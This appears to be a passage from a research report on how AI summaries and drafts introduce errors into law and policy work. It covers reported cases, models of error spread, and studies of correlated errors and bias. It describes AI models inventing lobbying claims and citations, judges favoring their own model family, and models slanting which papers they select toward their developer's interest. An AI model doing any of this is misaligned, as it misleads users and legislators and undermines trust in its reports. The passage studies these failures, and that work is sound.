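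The last row, where the source exists but doesn't support the statement, is the closest match for a policy tracker. A similar checker might flag a summary that says "may" where the bill says "shall", or a fine that no clause supports. But the benchmark doesn't test omissions. A summary that correctly cites Section 4(a) for the reporting duty would pass a citation check even if it left out the exemption in Section 4(c).

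## Reported errors in policy work and what is known of their influence

Since 2024, errors by AI models have surfaced in real policy work as well as in experiments. Some came from models used to summarize, as in most trackers, and others from models used to draft. An error in a summary misdescribes a law or proposal, while an error in a draft can end up in the law itself or in the document that argues for it. Of the four cases with the most public detail, only South Africa's concerns a government's policy on AI.

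| Case | What the model did | Policy area | Who found the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO's Report-Builder, 2025 | Summarized POLITICO's reporting for subscribers | Many | POLITICO's own journalists | POLITICO agreed to shut the tool down |
| Representative Luna's amendment, June 2026 | Wrote or edited an official summary | Defense and the border | Users of X | The office's stray chatbot text disappeared from the record |
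| Drafts sent to House lawyers, 2026 | Drafted bills | Many | The lawyers who revise bills | The lawyers reportedly spend longer on revisions |
| South Africa's draft AI policy, April 2026 | Apparently supplied references | AI | Journalists at News24 | The government withdrew the draft |

### POLITICO's tools for subscribers

In March 2025 POLITICO launched Capitol AI Report-Builder, which let POLITICO Pro subscribers generate 500-word reports on policy subjects from the outlet's archive. The reports had headlines and cited journalists' articles, but no editor read them. The tool is separate from the AI bill summaries that POLITICO Pro also advertises.

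Staff tested Politico's AI tool by asking what two invented groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. According to *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the tool answered that the weavers wanted stronger data privacy rights and that the plumbers supported the No Tax on Tips Act. It then described the act in some detail, including a $25,000 limit on the deduction. Because the act was a real bill, a subscriber who looked it up would have found the invented lobbying more believable.

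These examples are a poor guide to ordinary use, because few subscribers would ask about a guild that doesn't exist. Tani also describes an error that is more relevant to trackers. A report referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, years after the Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The tool had probably drawn on an article that was correct when POLITICO published it. POLITICO's product team later corrected the error. A tracker makes the same mistake when it keeps an old summary of an amended bill.

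The PEN Guild, the journalists' union, took POLITICO to arbitration. The union's contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools that would materially affect jobs, bargaining over them, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. The case also covered Live Summaries, a feature that posted unedited accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice presidential debate on POLITICO's homepage. Before the hearing, NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* alleged that one of these accounts used "criminal migrants", a phrase the stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. It also alleged that POLITICO removed the errors without publishing a correction.

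The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports findings that both tools had published factual errors or misinterpretations without human editing, including "glaring errors" from the Report-Builder. The arbitrator concluded that AI, "as used in these instances", couldn't yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

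These quotations from the ruling come from the union, which won. MediaPost's *AI Fail* reports that Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, obtained a transcript of the July 2025 hearing, so the evidence isn't limited to the union's account. POLITICO had told Semafor that subscribers were "thrilled" with the early results and that the tool was a work in progress. POLITICO's leaders compared it to a search engine for existing reporting.

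Both sides could be right, because the arbitrator was deciding whether POLITICO had broken a contract, not how often the reports were wrong. A tool can please most of its users and still produce errors that an editor would never have published. None of these accounts identifies a subscriber who acted on a faulty report. In 2026, more than a year after launching the Report-Builder, POLITICO agreed to close it and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

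### Chatbot text in the House record

In June 2026 the House Rules Committee's public record included a summary, submitted by Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office, of an amendment to the annual defense bill. The summary had a timestamp and the words "Claude responded" in the middle. According to The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment*, after X users shared screenshots, Luna said her staff had used AI for "spellcheck" on the summary but denied that they had used it for the amendment itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* records that the office reportedly corrected the summary later.

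The correction seems to have removed little besides the stray text. The garbled version opened with a note that the amendment was identical to a bill from the previous Congress. The description followed the stray text and said that the amendment "requires the Secretary of Defense to designate" activities at the southwest land border as a named operation. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, an official list of amendments to the bill, uses the same words. Claude's wording may therefore have stayed in the record after the evidence of its use was gone. If Claude only corrected the spelling, though, a staffer wrote the sentence.

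Nobody has reported that the summary was inaccurate. The case is useful mainly because it shows how easily a model's answer can enter an official record. The public learned of it only because a staffer carelessly copied one extra line, without which the summary would have looked like any other.

### Bills drafted with chatbots

The OECD's incident entry on error-filled bills traces back to a POLITICO article by Owen Dahlkamp. He interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes in detail what the officials told POLITICO.

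The reported errors are small but could change what a law does:

- Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI has trouble telling whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.
- A person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal program.
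- Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned that wrong references to existing statutes would introduce "thousands of bugs" into the legal system.

An accurate summary of such a bill could still describe a law that its sponsor never intended. Because the mistake is in the bill, checking the summary against it wouldn't reveal the problem.

The best-known claim in the story is that the lawyers spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. The Next Web attributes it to one anonymous person who had advised the office on technology, though its own introduction states the claim as fact. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* attributes it to POLITICO's "sources", in the plural. The OECD entry's machine-written summary gives no source. The claim may well be true, but the OECD entry makes the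 evidence for it look much stronger than it is. People had already dropped the attribution in at least one place, so the model that wrote the summary may only have copied them.

The office's workload figures don't settle the matter. POLITICO cited a 72% rise in requests, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the last Congress to 5,623 in the same period of this one. Over the first 13 months, the rise was only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. Subtracting the 60-day figures from the 13-month figures shows that requests after the first 60 days fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616, at a time when staff were presumably using more AI.

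Fewer requests can still mean more work if each one takes longer. Warren Burke, the current legislative counsel, testified in March that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He was "bracing" for AI to add to the workload, but this was a forecast. The office was already busy, having prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, almost three times as many as members introduced. Of its attorneys, 58% now have less than ten years of service there.

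These lawyers may also keep the errors from doing much damage. They read drafts closely before members introduce them, and POLITICO reported that neither chamber had voted on a bill known to be entirely AI-written. But McQue reports that Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, said policy staff worry that lobbyists will hand AI-written amendments directly to a committee, so the text could pass without a lawyer having read it. Priestley didn't know of any examples.

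### A withdrawn AI policy

South Africa published its first draft national AI policy on April 10, 2026, and withdrew it on April 26. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, grants and tax breaks. AcademicJobs' *The Discovery of Fictitious References in South Africa's Draft AI Policy* credits the news site News24 with finding at least six academic references to work that didn't exist. Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026) credits officials instead. But according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), the minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, admitted that the department had missed the references before publication.

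The six false references are about 9% of the 67. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, puts the share at 10% or more, which would require at least seven false references. The firm also infers that AI tools generated the whole draft policy. That goes beyond the evidence, since someone could have written the policy and used a chatbot only for the bibliography. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" for the false references, so the use of AI even for the citations is an inference, though a very likely one.

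This is the clearest case of a machine error affecting AI policy, but the error came from drafting, and no tracker was involved. The false references were to academic papers, not laws. Invented references are among the easiest errors to find, because anyone can search for a paper's title.

The withdrawal delayed the policy but may not change its content much. Fasken (2026), another law firm, expected the government's approach to stay broadly the same, because the draft was based on a policy framework from August 2024 that still stands. The government has since set up a new panel on AI policy. The University of Johannesburg's *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation* urged the panel to take up questions the draft had left out. If the panel does so, the false references will have indirectly led to a broader policy.

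### Governments that use AI to read law

Several governments now use AI to analyze law, although there is little public evidence of how well it works. McQue reports that in July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, required state agencies to use software from the startup Vulcan Technologies. The software scans existing rules and guidance for text that could be removed, and Youngkin aimed to cut regulation by a third. An error here could matter more than one in a tracker, because an agency might repeal a requirement that the software wrongly described as redundant, though McQue doesn't report any such repeal.

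Sources disagree about who uses Vulcan. McQue, citing the company, names the US Department of Education and a South Carolina political group as customers. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive denied working with either and said the company had never received a request for comment, although the article says it didn't respond to one.

Idaho considered a bill, *House Bill 917* (2026), that would require the use of AI to review administrative rules every year. In Congress, Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarizes bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a statement of each bill's regulatory impact, for less than a dollar per analysis, according to the Committee on House Administration. If the summary misses an exemption, the advice could miss it too, although a staffer may catch the error.

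Congress is also paying for new systems. The Committee on House Administration has announced an AI assistant for House staff and a replacement for the Rules Committee's amendment database, where Luna's summary appeared. The new database will generate some documents automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for a platform to develop models that analyze legislative data.

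Two examples of more cautious use suggest ways to limit the risk. The House drafting office's Comparative Print Suite uses language processing to show how a bill would change the US Code. The Next Web reports that it returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. The user then knows that a person has to do the work. A chatbot would probably have given an answer anyway. The Congressional Research Service tested machine summaries before publishing any. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that she wasn't confident in the accuracy of AI models' analysis and advised members to come to the service first.

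The most direct evidence that machine reading of law can shape a bill comes from Priestley. She told McQue that she had used language models to see how other states protect the data they hold about people. After the search brought up California's approach, she contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on California's. The bill is about data held by the state, not AI, and nobody has reported an error in the model's work. Priestley says another person reviews what she develops with these tools. But the search results influenced which state's law she copied, and if they had omitted California, the omission might have gone unnoticed.

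### More than 1,000 state AI bills

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters argued that companies couldn't comply with 50 sets of rules, and the number of state bills became part of the argument. News reports usually gave the figure as "more than 1,000", which PolitiFact attributed to the National Conference of State Legislatures. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later cited "1,200", according to a policy memo from the Institute for Family Studies.

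The size of the number depends mostly on what the counters included:

| Who counted | What they counted | Bills in 2025 | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | Bills related to AI | More than 1,000 | At least 75 at the time |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, to August 11 | All AI legislation active in the states | 1,065 | 219 |
| MultiState, late 2025 | AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 directly regulate AI companies |
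| International Association of Privacy Professionals, to July | Bills on private companies' use of AI that aren't limited to one sector | 56 | 6 |

The first three totals are close, and "more than 1,000" fairly describes any of them. But people also used the figure to describe something narrower. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) that the moratorium would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills". Many of the bills wouldn't have regulated anyone, since some only set up task forces or provided money. Changing "related to AI" to "regulatory" misstates the bills' scope, and a poor machine summary might make the same kind of error. By MultiState's count, about 2% of the year's bills became laws that directly regulate AI companies.

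The lowest count can also mislead, because the privacy association's tracker excludes bills limited to one sector. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) presents the tracker's 56 bills as the ones that opponents of state regulation fear, but a strict law on AI in health care could cost a company more than a vague general one. Sorting by subject gives different numbers again. The University of Florida counted 113 bills on consumer protection and 91 on transparency and labeling.

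Winters and Weiland used the Vanderbilt data in an analysis for lawmakers ahead of a House hearing on September 18, 2025. They argued that few AI bills become law and that Republican-leaning states had enacted more of them, with 62% coming from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. They described the remaining 846 bills as stalled, failed or vetoed. But the data ended on August 11, when California's legislature was still in session. The state's governor signed several AI bills that fall, including SB 53, a major law on the safety of advanced models. California's rank of 12th for enacted laws was therefore premature, and Winters and Weiland had made another status error, a human one based on a tracker's data, by counting some pending bills as dead.

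Nobody has shown that a language model was responsible for any of these totals. The Vanderbilt lab says it compiled its database from state records, mainly through LegiScan, a service that supplies bill data to other software. This leaves open whether a person, a keyword search or a model decided which bills were about AI. Either a model or a keyword search could have inflated the count by accepting bills that barely mention AI, and people could have changed "related" to "regulatory" without using either.

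It's also hard to say how much the number mattered. The moratorium failed in July 2025 despite the number, and the administration kept using a similar figure to argue for overriding state laws. Supporters of the moratorium already had other reasons, such as competition with China, so they might have voted the same way if the count had been 300.

### Why influence on AI law is hard to see

No public case shows an unreviewed tracker summary changing an AI law or an official decision about AI, or connects a specific machine error to something a government did. Tracker data does reach legislators, as the Colorado staff memo that used NCSL's bill counts and the analysis by Winters and Weiland show. Researchers have also drawn policy conclusions from machine tags, most clearly in the September 2026 study of federal AI documents by sector.

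An error in a summary could influence policy without leaving any public record. An aide who reads a summary and tells a legislator to ignore a bill doesn't usually publish the advice or cite the tracker. Confidentiality hides some of the evidence, often for good reasons. Donfried told members of Congress that "no one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS", and they would probably ask fewer questions without that promise.

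People also have reasons to keep quiet about using AI. One House staffer told POLITICO that it still feels taboo, and an aide who uses Claude for much of the office's work told The Philadelphia Inquirer they were unsure what the rules permit. Someone who might be breaking a rule has little reason to report that a chatbot's summary was wrong. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jacobs, 2026), which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed in June 2026, would partly address this by having the Defense Department disclose whether and how it used generative AI in any report or briefing to Congress. The proposal doesn't cover congressional offices, or a report whose author relied on a tracker without knowing that a model had written the entry.

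Corrections can also erase evidence that a tracker's error influenced policy work. If a tracker corrects a summary in May, a researcher who finds the same error in a committee memo in June may be unable to trace it to the tracker, even if the memo's author copied it from there in April. Trackers could preserve this evidence by keeping dated copies of every version.

With those copies, fabrications would be fairly easy to trace. Suppose a tracker wrongly reported that the invented incident-reporting bill has a fine of $10,000 a day, and the same fine later appeared in a committee memo. The memo's author must have got the figure from the tracker or from another source with the same error, because it isn't in the bill. Omissions would be harder to trace, because a memo's author who doesn't mention the research exemption might have relied on a faulty summary, or might have read the bill and left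 the exemption out to save space.

The reported cases can't show how common errors are. They don't include the number of correct summaries, and journalists hear mostly about mistakes that are embarrassing or easy to prove. Suppose trackers publish 10,000 machine summaries, of which 100 contain an invention and 1,000 omit something important. If people notice and report 20% of the inventions but only 1% of the omissions, the public will hear about 20 inventions and 10 omissions. Inventions will seem twice as common as omissions, although there are ten times as many omissions.

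Counting news stories would add a further error, because a search for AI mistakes in lawmaking could easily return a dozen results about two events. POLITICO's article on drafting led to at least two other articles and an OECD entry, and Luna's summary appeared in several outlets and an incident database.

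## Whether machine reading of AI law feeds errors back into it

A mistake in a tracker does more harm if it leads to further mistakes or makes existing ones harder to find. There are four ways this could happen:

- Reuse: people copy a wrong summary into memos, articles and new bills, which other models then summarize.
- Training and retrieval: later models learn from the summary or find it in a search.
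- Correlated errors: trackers that use similar models make the same mistake and seem to confirm one another.
- Machine checking: a model reviews the summaries and approves mistakes it would have made itself.

No one has publicly traced an error through a full loop of this kind in AI law. The evidence comes from tests of single steps, mostly on text other than AI law.

### How many errors stay in circulation

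Let u be the number of new errors that trackers publish each month, c the share of existing errors that people correct in a month, and b the share that people or models copy into another document. If S errors are in circulation now, next month there will be

S + u + bS − cS

The total stops changing when the new and copied errors together equal the corrected ones, which happens at

S = u / (c − b)

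With invented numbers, the stock of errors settles as follows:

| New errors a month (u) | Share corrected (c) | Share copied (b) | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 60 |
| 3 | 10% | 9% | 300 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% or more | It keeps growing |

The stock builds up slowly from zero, taking about seven months to reach half of 30 in the first row and about fourteen months to reach half of 60 in the second.

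Copying matters most for errors that people seldom correct. Suppose trackers publish three inventions and three omissions a month, and each month people correct 20% of the inventions in circulation but only 2% of the omissions. Without copying, the totals in circulation would level off at 15 inventions and 150 omissions. If people also copied 1% of each every month, the inventions would level off at about 16, while the omissions would double to 300.

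The model is crude. Only so many documents discuss any one bill, so no error can multiply forever, and an error about a dead bill eventually stops mattering. The real values of b and c are also unknown. A tracker could estimate c from a log of its corrections, though the estimate would be too high because the log leaves out errors that nobody found. It could find a minimum for b by searching the web for distinctive wording from entries it has since corrected.

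### Summaries of summaries

Suppose a tracker's summary of the hypothetical incident-reporting clause omits the research exemption. A staffer in another state drafts a similar bill from the summary, also without the exemption, and the bill passes. The tracker's summary of the second law can then be accurate without mentioning an exemption, so comparing it with the law would not reveal that the omission began as an error in the first summary.

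Drafting a bill from a summary of another state's law is the most serious form of reuse, but it depends on a drafter who never opens the original bill. Someone who wants to imitate another state's law would normally copy its wording, which is easier than writing new clauses from a summary. Chatbots weaken this safeguard a little because they can turn a one-paragraph summary into a full bill in seconds, and some congressional staff already use them for drafting.

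A less dramatic form of reuse is a chain of rewrites, in which a memo paraphrases a tracker, an article paraphrases the memo, and a model summarizes the article. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve a sentence's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. When five models paraphrased scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed either more or less certainty than the original. Across the study's tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Instructions to preserve certainty helped but didn't solve the problem.

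The changes built up more in some kinds of text than in others. In radiology reports, one Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Independent errors at the same rate would have affected 67% by then. In scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. These figures depend on a model's judgments of which sentence sounded more certain. Those judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did, but the raters agreed only weakly with one another.

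*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that information degrades over repeated rewriting, mainly in chains of translation, where distortion depended on the languages. A tracker that uses machine translation to cover foreign laws could introduce such distortion before anyone reuses its summaries.

Neither study tested statutes, where "may" usually grants permission instead of expressing doubt as it does in a radiology report. The findings apply more directly to statements about a law's reach or prospects, such as "the bill may cover open models" or "the committee is likely to amend it".

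Long chains may be uncommon, mainly because trackers normally summarize the bill itself, so each new summary doesn't inherit earlier mistakes. There are exceptions, such as BillTrack50's tool, which also reads the state's own summary where one exists.

### Old summaries as material for new models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that models get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models, a process they called model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and in the late stage the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

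Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one AI law in 1,000 has an unusual kind of exemption, and a model writes 1,000 summaries, each with a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a new model trained only on those summaries would have no examples of the exemption, and neither would any model trained on the new model's output.

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained successive versions of a small Meta model, each on text the previous version had generated. Performance fell when they kept none of the original training text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it in every round.

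Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that discarding the original data is unrealistic, since the internet keeps old text when new text arrives. They trained a series of small models on short stories. If each model's output replaced the previous training data, errors grew. If the output was added to the earlier data, errors stayed level or fell. They also analyzed a simplified mathematical version. Let E be the error of the first model. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n × E, which grows without limit. With accumulation, round i adds at most E/i², so the total can never exceed

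E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64 × E

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data prevents collapse if the models are well behaved enough, but that some models can collapse severely even when data accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of machine-written data can cause some collapse, and that a high enough ratio of real data keeps training stable.

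Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of performance to the disappearance of rare cases. They concluded that developers can readily avoid several of the worst scenarios but should take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss matters most for law, because an unusual exemption is a rare case. But the original data here are official texts, which legislatures keep online and developers have no reason to discard. A model summarizing a bill for a tracker also has the bill in its prompt, so it doesn't have to rely on its training for the exemption.

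Retrieval is a quicker route, because a chatbot that searches the web could find a faulty summary on the day a tracker publishes it, with no new training. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated what happens when models keep finding their own earlier answers. They had a model answer a question from web pages, turned an answer into an online article, added the article to the model's sources and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This still happened in about 75% of runs in the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, even after Druck and Smith allowed for quality.

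Such articles are probably common already. Druck and Smith ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026, and it classed 42.7% as wholly or partly machine-written. The figure was 27.5% for questions that didn't ask for a comparison of products, places or other named things. Detectors make mistakes, and Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, Graphite, with a commercial interest in how chatbots choose their sources. The simulations also left out new human writing published in the meantime.

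More importantly for law, the study excluded questions with a single factual answer, like whether a bill exempts researchers. "Which state AI laws matter most?" has no single factual answer. Repeated retrieval could plausibly narrow the answer to the same five laws every time and drop an obscure sixth that would have appeared in some of the earlier answers, without necessarily introducing a false statement.

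*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a test in which 67% of the available pages were machine-written. Such pages made up more than 80% of what the search system retrieved, yet the accuracy of its answers stayed stable. This offers some reassurance, but the machine-written pages in the test were of high quality. A tracker can avoid most of the risk by restricting its model to official texts, as LexisNexis says it does, but it can't restrict the chatbots its readers use.

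### Different models with the same mistakes

If two trackers agree that a law has no research exemption, a reader will probably trust them more than either one alone. How much more trust is justified depends on how often the trackers make the same mistake. Suppose each tracker is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and only 1.2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If one tracker is wrong in 60% of the cases where the other is, both will be wrong on 6% of questions, and 6.5% of the answers they agree on will be wrong, so the second tracker adds little.

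*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger set of models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they should therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes may be common to all of them.

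Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, that rate would always be 100%. The example depends instead on how often both models are wrong at once, so its 60% is a different quantity.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models also share errors on legal questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote couldn't show which one. Trackers that follow the advice of Semitsu and colleagues to combine several models by majority vote may therefore get less accurate results than they would from the best single model.

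The link is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, presumably on other questions, and an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once. There is less reason to expect shared errors when models read a bill, because the answers are in the text.

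Models also sometimes disagree about AI policy. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that their five models gave different scores partly because some concepts, such as content authentication, may be ambiguous or contested in the models' training text. Such disagreement is useful to a tracker because it shows where a definition needs work. Errors that several models are likely to share are more dangerous, such as reading any mention of oversight as a discussion of failed oversight.

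### Models that check other models

Suppose a model makes ten errors a month in its drafts, and a second model catches seven of them before publication. Three errors are published, as in the table of invented numbers. If the second model has the same weaknesses as the first and catches only four, six are published. With 10% of published errors corrected and 5% copied each month, the steady number of published errors doubles from 60 to 120. The tracker's staff might not notice, because the second model approves more drafts and the summaries appear to be improving.

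There is good evidence that a model is less reliable at checking another model's work when the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grader tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked down models that were more accurate than itself.

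A model may also show self-preference, which means scoring its own writing higher than it deserves. Simple comparisons can exaggerate this bias, since a model that rates its own answers highly may just have written better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) adjusts for this by subtracting a trusted estimate of each answer's quality from the model's score. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that couldn't answer a hard question may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. The paper therefore compares how often a model prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers those of a similarly capable model.

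Some evidence of bias remains after such adjustments. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found that AI judges preferred models from their own family. One of these studies looked at judges that score answers against a list of criteria, which is how a tracker would probably set up a check.

On the other side, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that when judges didn't know who had produced the work, they stopped favoring their own and slightly disfavored it. With labels added, they gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true.

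*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in coding agents. The researchers gave each agent sets of four answers, all written by the same model but labeled with the names of four different models. An unbiased agent would have picked each name 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labeled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and answers labeled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex rated the two names equally on the proofs but favored GPT-4o on more general questions. Both agents became unbiased on the general questions when the researchers told them to load only the question and answer columns. A tracker can do the same by removing the writer's name before the check.

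Hiding the name doesn't help if neither model knows enough about the subject. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested models on the explanatory statements that accompany Romanian bills. It concluded that a machine judge without knowledge of the subject can assess the structure of a text but miss factual errors, and that the main risk was "contextual ignorance" rather than ideology. A checker that can read the bill is better placed, though the clinical-notes research suggests it will still spot additions much better than omissions.

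### Comparing AI law with tax law

Errors in summaries of tax law can spread in all of these ways too. Tax statutes are long, full of exceptions and frequently amended, and plenty of people read about them instead of reading them. AI law might still be unusual in four respects:

| Possible difference | AI law | Tax law |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the reader | Companies that AI laws regulate make the models that summarize those laws. | Tax software companies have a stake in filing rules, but they are a tiny share of taxpayers. |
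| Whether the reader leans one way | A model might favor AI, or the company that made it. | A model might have political leanings on taxes, but its maker's business isn't usually the subject. |
| How settled the vocabulary is | Terms like "frontier model" are recent, and few courts have interpreted them. | Courts and tax agencies have interpreted many of the main terms for decades. |
| Whether the law changes the reader | Rules on training and outputs can change the models that read the next law. | Tax rules affect a developer's costs, but rarely its model's answers. |

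Of the differences between AI law and tax law, AI law's unsettled vocabulary has the clearest link to actual errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its classifier overstated coverage of risks when a document used governance-related language, and researchers then drew conclusions from those tags. A tax classifier could also misunderstand a category, but its designers could often borrow a definition that courts had tested. Readings of tax law are also checked regularly, because people file returns and agencies dispute them, while an AI law may go years before a court explains what it means. This difference should shrink as courts and regulators interpret the new terms.

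### Do models favor AI companies?

It would be worrying if models described laws in ways that suited their makers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but none had a model summarize an AI bill.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) ran the most direct test of loyalty to a developer. They registered their methods in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. On their scale, 0 means no difference in treatment, and 1 means a model was entirely favorable to its own company and entirely unfavorable to the others.

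| Company | Partiality toward itself | Evidence of bias? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 0.05 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.04 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.00 | No |
| Meta | 0.00 | No |
| Google | −0.01 | No |

One of the 25 prompts asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model answered that the allegation alone wasn't a valid reason. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favorable, and a neutral lawyer might have given the same answer. They didn't report a separate result for the regulation prompt. At all four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least biased. The newer models may really be less biased, or they may have been better at recognizing a test.

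Betley and colleagues found a bias in a task much closer to summarizing. A user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one and asked only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. Claude Fable 5 listed a paper about how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user already worked there. Its summaries of that paper also made a stronger case for leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, averaging 60 rather than 53 on a scale from 0 (an argument for staying) to 100 (an argument for leaving). OpenAI's models showed no bias on this task, and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models and warn against using the results to rank companies.

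The drop from 50% to 15% is a change in selection, and every summary in those answers could have been accurate. A similar bias in a tracker would affect which provisions its summaries mention, and readers would see only ordinary omissions. When Anthropic had made the offer, about 55% of Claude Fable 5's answers mentioned a possible conflict of interest, while answers from most of the other models almost never did.

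A model might also favor AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries from real job records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%. The models also overestimated how many degrees AI programs award, by about 28% more than for similar computing programs. Every model showed both effects. But overestimating AI salaries doesn't imply opposing AI laws, and someone who expects AI to be powerful might want more regulation.

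Models don't seem to play down the most serious risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed on the same question. The researchers' mean was higher (16.2%) because some gave very high estimates.

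The models' answers varied much less than the researchers'. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models gave more similar answers than older ones. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published surveys and developers' training choices, and warns that the models may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. A legislative aide who asks five chatbots about AI risk could easily mistake their similar answers for agreement among experts. The study used a single prompt in English, so other wordings might produce a wider spread.

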